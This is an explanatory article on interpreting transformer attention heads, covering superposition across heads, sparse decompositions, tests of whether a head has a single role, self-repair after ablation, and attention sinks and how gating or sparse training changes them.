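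The other head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the texts where it attended most strongly contained such a question. This time the vectors formed one continuous cloud. In every example the researchers examined, the OV circuit copied information from the attended position. The QK circuit matched signs that the model was about to produce some kind of content with signs that it had marked that content as relevant. The content could be an answer to a question, a label for the sentiment of a text, or a speaker in a dialogue.

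These cases involve different features, so they could be separate behaviours with a similar form. To check, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, although these were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream. In the line-length head, by contrast, the features closest to a year were all about years. The team's best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general role, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test it on new examples.

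### Behaviours spread over several heads

A head can have several unrelated roles because its output has many dimensions, often 64 or 128. It can write different results in different directions, which later layers can distinguish. A neuron in an MLP layer writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

Attention superposition spreads a behaviour over several heads that also take part in other behaviours, which makes each head harder to interpret. Suppose two heads both attend during behaviours A and B. During A, each head adds 1 to the residual stream in the same direction, for a total of 2. During B, one adds 1 and the other adds −1, for a total of 0. A later layer that reads this direction responds only to A, even though the attention patterns of both heads show both behaviours. *Towards Understanding the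 Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an artificial example in which two heads share five behaviours.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model, using multitoken transcoders. These are networks that imitate an attention layer with a large number of features, in this case 100,000. An encoder first computes how active each feature *m* is at each position. The feature then moves between positions according to its own attention pattern, which is a fixed mixture of the patterns of the model's heads:

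patternₘ(*i*, *j*) = *c*ₘ₁ × weight₁(*i*, *j*) + *c*ₘ₂ × weight₂(*i*, *j*) + …

Finally, a decoder predicts the layer's output at each position from the features that arrive there. For example, if a feature has coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 for two heads, and these heads give a token attention weights of 0.5 and 0.9, then 0.66 of the feature's activity at that token moves to the attending position. Many features had clear patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

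Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. They presented this work as preliminary and regarded it as moderate evidence for superposition. The result suggests that behaviours are spread over heads. But letting a feature use several heads would also help if those heads all did the same thing, as when a layer has several induction heads, and each head would then still be easy to understand alone.

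Behaviours may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with two autoencoders trained on the layers separately. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features. They had picked these layers because both contained clear induction heads, so the overlap may be unusually large.

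A year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real large language model. They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

### One previous-token behaviour in many heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found shared behaviours in a small four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method divides the model's weights instead of its internal vectors, writing each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Training aims for the model to need only a few pieces for any given text, and for its output to stay the same when any combination of the others is removed.

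One head in the second layer looks like a previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, though less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece, active at 97% of tokens, and a key piece active almost everywhere. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect.

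The same query piece is also involved in non-semantic attention. It interacts with another key piece that is active at punctuation, brackets, newlines and words such as "the" and "and", which together make up about 16% of tokens. This pair contributes substantially to the attention most heads in the layer give to earlier commas, full stops and newlines. The apparent previous-token head therefore has at least two behaviours and shares both with other heads.

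That fits the definition of attention superposition, but the method makes sharing easy to find. Each query piece covers all the heads in a layer by design, so removing one changes every head. A piece that is nearly always active could combine similar computations that the heads perform separately. The heads also seem to write their results in largely different directions, so they may not be moving the same information. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the decomposition only partly meets its own requirement about removing pieces in any combination. More encouragingly, the decomposition consistently used between about 6,500 and 7,000 pieces when the number available varied eightfold.

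### Replacing heads with smaller units

He and colleagues tried to separate mixed behaviours by training thousands of small heads to reproduce the output of each attention layer, a method they call low-rank sparse attention. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in a layer, and only the 64 most active ones contribute at any token. Each has a one-dimensional output. Its activity at position *i* is

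*z*ᵢ = weight(*i*, 1) × *v*₁ + weight(*i*, 2) × *v*₂ + …

where each *v* is a single number, and the small head adds *z*ᵢ times a fixed direction to the residual stream. The terms of the sum show how much each attended token contributed, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value no longer stands out.

Many small heads are very specific. One performs induction only for the word "you", and two of Pythia's original induction heads contribute almost equally to this behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, six small heads fetch the numbers in "36 + 62 =". Of the three that fetch the first number, one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

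He and colleagues also calculated how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of a small head's output. One was enough for about half of Pythia's small heads, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed more. If the small heads are the right units, this supports the idea that many behaviours are spread over more than one head.

It is difficult to establish that a head has a single role. Small heads used to reconstruct a layer's output were about as interpretable as features from sparse autoencoders, scoring higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. But they left about 11% of the variance in that output unexplained, and most of them were inactive. Their queries and keys are also as large as those of the original heads, because smaller ones made the reconstruction much worse. Groups of small heads have to share these queries and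 keys to limit the computing resources the method needs.

The small heads learn their own attention patterns, which the model itself may never compute. These patterns fit slightly better than the original ones. When He and colleagues kept the original queries and keys, the unexplained variance rose from 11.2% to 12.4%. One-dimensional outputs can also divide a behaviour too finely. Luger and colleagues point out that copying then becomes many separate units, such as one for "you" and another for surnames, when it might be simpler to describe copying as one behaviour.

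### Features of a layer's output

A sparse autoencoder can instead learn features from the summed output of all the heads in a layer, so a behaviour spread over several heads still appears as one direction. Jermyn and colleagues found these features broadly interpretable, and found the autoencoders more convenient to train than multitoken transcoders because training can use one position at a time. However, the heads that contribute to a feature vary from prompt to prompt, and the feature shows only what arrived at the attending position. It does not help explain why any head attended where it did.

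These autoencoders have also wasted much of their capacity on features that never become active. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) linked this to the low effective rank of attention outputs, meaning that the outputs effectively use few dimensions. To calculate effective rank, they divided each singular value of the outputs by the sum of all the singular values, then raised *e* to the power of the entropy of these shares. Clark and colleagues used the same entropy measure for the spread of attention weights. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Overlap between the outputs of different heads may be one reason attention outputs have a lower effective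 rank.

Features normally begin training in random directions, which fit such outputs poorly. The researchers instead started them within the directions that the outputs mainly use. Together with a different optimiser, this reduced the share of inactive features from 87% to below 1% in a million-feature autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Directions within a head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small into singular directions, which are computed directly from the model's weights. Franco and Crovella had used such directions to trace attention scores. Ahmad and colleagues gave each direction an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, then trained the strengths to be as low as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals.

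| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy with all directions | Accuracy with those kept | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right name | 8.7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Choose a larger number | 4.8% | – | – | 0.33 |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is good, but an exact-match score of 0.33 does not support the claim that pruning had minimal impact on the number task. In most of the matrices, the suppressed directions also kept receiving values from an altered version of the prompt. The percentages therefore show how few directions distinguish the two prompts, not how few the model needs to process the sentence.

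Ahmad and colleagues interpreted three directions in a head known for copying names. One separates names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went". Another responds to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention. The third responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of a text as to later ones, and other heads have similar directions whatever the task. So the head may combine its work on names with a general response to the first position.

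Singular directions are always at right angles to one another, and a model has no obvious reason to arrange its behaviours that way. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge having no formal justification for treating each direction as a separate function. They tested only one small model, and their masks don't establish what each direction causes.

### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Even if a head is the right unit, researchers need to decide what would show that it has a particular role. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence that papers often combine.

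| Evidence | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero and measure the damage to the answer |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier to read the task from the head's output |
| Same-prompt repair | After the ablation, restore the head's original output at some positions |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Insert the head's output from one prompt into another that asks for a different computation |

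Quirke tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times, with 25 questions of each kind. In most combinations of model and task, including a control task on facts, Quirke found up to five heads whose removal harmed that task more than any other task.

Qwen's clock-time questions seemed a promising case for finding a head with a single role. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. On the other tasks, the largest drop was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's original output at the question tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore mattered mainly while the model was reading the question, and might have been identifying the operation then.

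Quirke then took the head's output from a question that added hours and inserted it into one that subtracted them. The log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both questions asked for the same operation. Other answers connected with the first question also became more likely. The head's output had carried over general information about the first question, not specifically the instruction to add.

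Other heads that mattered during reading gave even less sign of transfer.

| Model and task | Damage repaired at the question | Change in log-probability of the other question's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of numbers | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 95% | −0.210 |
| Mistral, dates | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 95% | +0.126, with similar movement in controls |

The other kinds of evidence also had weaknesses. A classifier identified the task from the selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy, but it did at least as well with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Qwen's leading arithmetic head mattered almost only while the model was producing its answer. On a larger set of 120 arithmetic questions, removing it changed 9.2% of the answers from right to wrong. Removing it did the same to 10% of answers on another task, mostly questions about time, so "arithmetic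 head" would have been a misleading name.

### Could the transfer test have missed a role?

A failed transfer is informative only if the test could have detected a successful one. Quirke averaged internal vectors from examples of a task to get a direction representing that task. When the prompt did not specify the task, adding this direction raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80%. But it never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The clock-time test also had to overcome an explicit instruction.

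For that harder case, Quirke trained three copies of a two-layer model to add or subtract numbers and give the last digit. In one copy, a single internal vector largely determined the operation. Intervening on this vector switched the operation in up to 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random change. The other two copies formed no such vector, so Quirke could not test the method on them. The successful copy stored the operation in the residual stream, so the result doesn't show that the method would find an operation in the output of an attention head.

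Quirke also looked for a portable operation in longer calculations such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*. A direction in Qwen clearly distinguished addition from subtraction, but adding it produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts either way. In one of the two cases, the intervention barely affected the model, so the failure there means little. The equivalent test in Llama failed its checks and provides no evidence.

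Quirke's conclusions are cautious. The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and most of its results have no confidence intervals. The questions also followed fixed templates. The operation might be stored in MLP layers or in groups of heads. Groups of heads are plausible because there is evidence that heads share behaviours. If so, the instruction to subtract would remain in all the heads that Quirke left unchanged.

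Transfer is also the wrong standard for some roles. A previous-token head only needs to attend to the previous token in each prompt and move the right information. It doesn't need to store an operation that works in another prompt. The results are evidence against the claim that these heads carry a reusable instruction such as "add", but not against every claim that they have a role.

### Compensation after an ablation

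Necessity is less straightforward than it looks, because later heads can change their behaviour when an earlier one is missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares two quantities for each head. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the score of the next token, without passing through later layers. The other is how much the score actually falls after an ablation. The difference is roughly the amount that later parts of the model make up for:

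compensation ≈ direct effect − actual fall in the score

If a head directly adds 2 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.4. The researchers replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from other texts and measured this compensation on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found that the model compensated for many heads in later layers.

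*Copy Suppression* (2023) identifies two ways this happens in GPT-2 when it completes sentences with the right name. After the researchers removed three heads that copy the name, backup heads attended to it more and copied it themselves. Another group of heads, which normally attend to the name and make it less likely, attended to it less and so suppressed it less. Both changes helped the score recover, but only the backup heads took over the missing function.

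A head's role depends on the rest of the model because heads can compensate for one another. For example, a suppressing head may seem only to hinder the right answer, and its compensating role appears only when another head is removed. Researchers can separate a head's own effect from this compensation by removing the head twice, once letting the outputs of later heads change and once holding them at their original values.

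### What a claim about a head should predict

A claim about a head's role is useful if it predicts what the head will do on text that wasn't used to form the claim. It should predict where the head will attend, where it won't, what it will write, and which answers will change if the head is removed. The claim "This head links the parts of a year" fails on 1990, while the description of the answer-selection head is too vague to be proved wrong. Luger and colleagues note that a language model could check a precise description against every example in a large collection of texts.

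The same standard applies to heads that attend mostly to a sink. The description "this head does nothing" predicts that removing the head will not change any answer, which is unlikely to be true of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. The description "this head attends to the BOS token unless the previous token is an apostrophe" predicts both where the attention will move and when removing the head will matter. Under this description, attending to the sink is part of the head's single role. Luger and colleagues would like to know how often heads attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another otherwise.

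To test whether a head that attends to commas reads stored context, researchers can swap the commas' vectors between texts, as Chauhan and colleagues did with full stops. A prediction about the model's answer should also take other heads into account. If most heads in a layer attend to punctuation, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, removing one may change very little even when the stored context matters.

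He and colleagues labelled some of their small heads "attention sinks", which describes where they attend but not what they contribute. A BOS token at the start of every text always has the same value, so a small head that attends only to it always writes in the same direction, and only the strength can vary. If that output is a constant correction, replacing it with its average should leave the model's answers unchanged. If the answers change, the model is using the amount of attention to the BOS token as information, for example as a sign that a head has found no match.

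## Can models be changed so that their attention is easier to read?

Some researchers retrain a model to use far fewer links between tokens, and others give each head a way to do nothing, so that it no longer needs an attention sink. Both changes can leave most of an attention pattern empty with little or no loss in performance. Sparse training also shrinks the circuits (the sets of components a model needs for a task). But nobody seems to have tested whether attention weights explain answers better once the sinks are gone, and a retrained model may compute its answers differently from the original.

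### Removing most of a trained model's attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took finished models and trained them further to attend to as few tokens as possible. Penalising ordinary attention weights would not work well, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero and many tiny weights can still carry information. They therefore gave every pair of tokens in every head a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). It opens with probability

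*p*(*i*, *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ))

If the dot product of query and key is 3, the gate opens 95% of the time, and if it is −3, only 5% of the time. The head then computes

output(*i*) = gate(*i*, 1) × weight(*i*, 1) × *v*₁ + gate(*i*, 2) × weight(*i*, 2) × *v*₂ + …

The weights still come from an ordinary softmax, so training can start from the original model's parameters. It minimises

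expected number of open gates + *λ* × (loss − *τ*)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text and *τ* is the highest acceptable loss. The factor *λ* rises while the loss is above *τ*, which shifts the emphasis to prediction, and falls while the loss is below *τ*, which lets training close more gates.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
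| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss *τ* | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Open gates | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their loss targets. These targets allowed perplexity to rise by about 2% and 4%, though Draye and colleagues describe the original loss as retained. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. The texts were short, so the researchers also trained a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens. It found a hidden sentence about as often as an ordinary version (91.9% against 91.8%), a result they call preliminary.

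On average, a head in the sparse GPT-2 has fewer than ten open gates in a text of 64 tokens. Most tokens therefore attend to nothing in most heads, which ordinary softmax attention does not allow. Attention to the first token stays high throughout the later layers of the original GPT-2, but in the sparse version it appears mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onwards.

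Much of the attention that training removed was therefore probably sink attention, which had moved little information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. This is misleading for sinks, because a head needs a sink unless it has another way to switch off.

A token can also affect the head's output when its gate is closed. Suppose softmax gives "Paris" a weight of 0.6 and two other tokens 0.2 each, and only the gate for "Paris" is open. The head adds 0.6 times the value vector of "Paris", and that 0.6 still depends on the scores of the other two.

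### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then tested whether sparse attention makes answers easier to trace. They ranked heads by how much patching each one changed the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, then kept the fewest top-ranked heads that preserved 90% of that preference. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a string of letters, while the sparse version needed nine, and those nine showed cleaner induction patterns.

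On four other tasks, such as choosing the right name or completing a function's documentation, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between tokens. The reduction in heads is better evidence than the reduction in links, since the training penalised links rather than heads. The reduction in links is also less impressive because these models have hundreds of times fewer links to begin with.

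Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, became simpler too. Across ten graphs for GPT-2, the sparse version needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs to account for 90% of the influence between two features. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate has no effect to calculate.

In one graph, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence that features for "large" had on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. With so few heads, the researchers could also examine why these heads attended to "large", and they found that the heads' keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large".

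### Training with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the model's weights instead of its attention. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

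They trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense (ordinary) models with the same loss. One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. The first feed-forward layer produces one signal that marks the position of the opening quotation mark and another that records its type. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. A heat map would show only that the head attended to the opening quotation mark, while the circuit also shows why it attended there and what it copied.

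In another circuit, attention that would look meaningless on a heat map helps determine whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. One head spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, and its value vectors mark opening brackets, so its output is an average that grows with the number of open brackets. A second head attends almost entirely to a learned sink unless this average is high enough, so the sink acts as a threshold.

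Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict errors. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. It did fail to close long nested lists correctly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, where the model treated a flat list as nested. Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone.

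These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser also makes a model less capable. This trade-off is milder in larger models, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Explaining each circuit by hand took about a day of work, although they had chosen tasks that looked simple. They do not expect to train frontier models this way. A year later, Barez and colleagues still listed scale and unstable training as the method's main limitations.

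### Gates that switch off a head

Gated attention also lets a head do nothing, but its purpose is better performance. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 designs. In a simple version, each head multiplies its output by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output(*i*) = σ(**w** · *x*ᵢ) × output(*i*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the normalised residual stream at the attending position, **w** is a vector the head learns, and σ is the sigmoid function. The gate depends on the current token, so a head can switch off at one position and not at another. A finer version has a separate gate for each coordinate of the output.

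The table compares models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The first column of numbers shows the average share of attention that goes to the first token.

| Gate | First token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
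| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| One per coordinate, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row strongly supports the idea that sinks let heads do nothing. A gate that can only halve a head's output leaves the sink almost unchanged, while a gate that can close nearly removes the sink. Gating the value vectors removes most of the massive activations but leaves much of the sink, so the sink does not depend on those activations. Qiu and colleagues write that gating the value vectors does not reduce attention to the first token, but their own figures show a fall of more than a third.

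The best gate also raised the score on MMLU from 58.8 to 60.8. Removing the sink doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the gate that can't fall below 0.5 achieved nearly half of the reduction in perplexity while the sink remained. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the extra non-linear step between the value and output matrices.

On a long-context test, smaller models scored about the same with gates (79.8) as without (79.5) on texts of 32,000 tokens, the length used in the last stage of training. When the researchers extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens without retraining, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention.

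These figures cover only the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that disrupting part of the mechanism behind a sink in GPT-2 can move the sink instead of removing it, so a test for sinks should check other positions too.

### Learned sink biases

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and MiMo-V2-Flash use a learned sink bias, an extra term that each head adds to its softmax denominator. Su and colleagues also describe a version that always adds 1 instead, which cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, and another that gives each head an extra learned key and value. They point out that researchers have no standard test for comparing these designs.

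A proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) helps to explain why a learned bias did not replace the first token as the sink in every head in the *MiniMax Sparse Attention* test. It shows that adding a bias *b* is exactly the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by a gate:

gate(*i*) = σ(ln(*e*^score(*i*, 1) + *e*^score(*i*, 2) + …) − *b*)

If the bias *b* is 6 and three tokens have scores of 1, 0 and 0, the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials is 1.55, so the gate is σ(−4.45), or about 0.012. This shrinks the ordinary weights of 58%, 21% and 21% to about 0.7%, 0.2% and 0.2%. Unlike Qiu and colleagues' gate, this one has no learned vector of its own. It can close only when all the scores are low compared with *b*, so attention to the first token may still be useful in a head that requires finer control.

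A more radical option is to drop the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Ran-Milo trained a one-layer model with ReLU attention that solved an artificial task without a sink, and sigmoid attention removed sinks from small language models. But *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing normalisation harms performance or makes training less stable, while gates reduce the need for sinks without these problems.

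### Keeping the sink in one place

A sink causes less trouble for a reader who knows where it is, but sinks are harder to locate in diffusion language models. These models start from a text made of mask tokens and fill in many positions at once over several steps. They have no causal mask, and their sinks move from step to step, often from one mask token to another. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that these moving sinks have short value vectors, like sinks in other language models. In LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, the average value vector length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens.

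They added a special token that can attend only to itself, so it can't collect information from the text. Every other token can attend to it. The next table gives average scores over eight benchmarks, calculated from their results. The models in the first two rows started from trained Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Unchanged | With a sink token | With gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
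| 1.5 billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The sink token helped in all three cases and worked about equally well when placed at the end of the text. Gates harmed the larger model, possibly because the researchers added them to a model that had learned to work without them. The result is not strong evidence against gates in models trained with them from the start.

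Peng and colleagues also kept the sink, and tried to help ordinary language models form it earlier. They proposed two remedies, neither of which adds parameters:

- The first changes the training loss. A model normally has to predict the first real word from the BOS token alone, which teaches it little more than how often texts begin with each word. Peng and colleagues dropped this prediction, so that the BOS position could serve only as a sink.
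- The second, force-sink masking, reserves a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first position. At every layer, it sets all other coordinates to zero at that position, and the reserved ones to zero everywhere else. The model no longer needs massive activations to make the first token distinctive.

They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The table shows results for the middle of three learning rates, with accuracy averaged over five benchmarks.

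| Method | Share of heads with a sink | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.0% | 53.4% |
| Gated attention | 0.8% | 55.4% |
| Changed loss | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| Force-sink masking | 74.7% | 55.4% |
| Both remedies | 74.9% | 54.9% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that forming a sink early helps and that models with more sinks perform better. The table does not support this as a general rule, since gated attention did just as well with almost no sinks. Among the unchanged models, the one with the fewest sinks (33.2% of heads, at the highest learning rate) was the most accurate. With five times as much data, however, the advantage of gates shrank while the two remedies remained effective. Performance seems to depend on whether a head has a reliable way to do nothing, with or without a sink.

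### Better explanations or tidier ones?

Removing a sink makes a heat map easier to look at, but may not make it a better explanation. The proof about learned biases shows that, for given scores, a bias shrinks all the weights on the text by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If "waste" ranked below "was" before, it still does. Training with a bias may change the scores, but the new ones aren't necessarily better guides to what influenced the answer.

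Gates can even make an attention pattern more misleading. In an ordinary head, a weight of 99% on the BOS token suggests that the head is contributing little. A gated head can put 58% of its attention on a content word and then multiply the result by 0.01, so a heat map shows strong attention to the word even though the head contributes almost nothing. Readers of a gated model should therefore multiply each weight by the gate or, if every coordinate has its own gate, measure the length of the gated contribution. The same caution applies to Santana and Vico's measurements in Qwen3.5-4B, because a share of 55% does not show how much remained after gating.

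The binary gates of Draye and colleagues are more informative. A closed gate means that the head moved no information directly between two positions, whereas with a small softmax weight it may still have moved some. An open gate identifies the position the head attended to, but that position may hold information from elsewhere in the text. Because so few gates are open, this information is much easier to trace to its source.

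Gao and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they gave some of their models learned sink biases. They report that this led to "cleaner attention circuits" without much effect on the loss. This is encouraging, but the models were small and trained on Python code, and the weights in a cleaner circuit may still not predict what happens when a token is removed. The experiments by Draye and colleagues don't settle the question either, because their training removed most other attention along with the sinks.

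A better test would train two models that differ only in whether their heads have gates, then remove the tokens that receive the most attention from each model's input. If sinks make attention unreliable, the gated model's attention weights should predict the effects of removal more accurately, at least after they are multiplied by the gates. Researchers could also check whether a plain average over heads comes closer to AT2's accuracy in the gated model. AT2 uses ablations to learn which heads are reliable.

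### Does the changed model explain the original?

A sparse model may give nearly the same answers as the original but compute them differently. Something similar happened with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial classifiers, which matched another model's predictions while attending very differently. Draye and colleagues added a penalty to keep their models' predictions close to those of the originals, but it doesn't require the models to compute those predictions in the same way.

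They compared the most important heads in the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 on two tasks, and 40% to 50% were the same. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many heads they compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 14%, and two random sets of 60 about 42%. Individual links overlapped much less, with 5% to 10% of the sparse model's links among the strongest in the corresponding original head, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

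Draye and colleagues accept that the sparse model is not simply a pruned copy, and regard the differences as an expected result of training a model to organise its computation more simply. Some of the 61 heads in the original copying circuit may have been backups or duplicates that training removed. If so, the nine remaining heads could still show the original mechanism. But the low overlap between links suggests that training did more than remove spare heads.

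Evidence from weight-sparse models is somewhat more favourable. Gao and colleagues predicted the error on long nested lists from a sparse circuit, and dense models of similar ability also made this error. This suggests that the dense models also average over brackets, although they could fail on long lists for another reason. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate internal vectors between the two at each layer. They changed the sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker. Because the two models were trained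 to match, the experiment doesn't show that a sparse model trained separately would work like a dense one.

The objection matters most when the sparse model is only a stand-in. If a company used the sparse OLMo in place of the original, an explanation of the sparse model would be an explanation of the system in use. An explanation of a model such as Qwen3.5 also describes the system in use, because there is no ungated original. Weight-sparse models are too expensive to replace dense ones, so researchers have to test any mechanism they find in a weight-sparse model on the dense model too.
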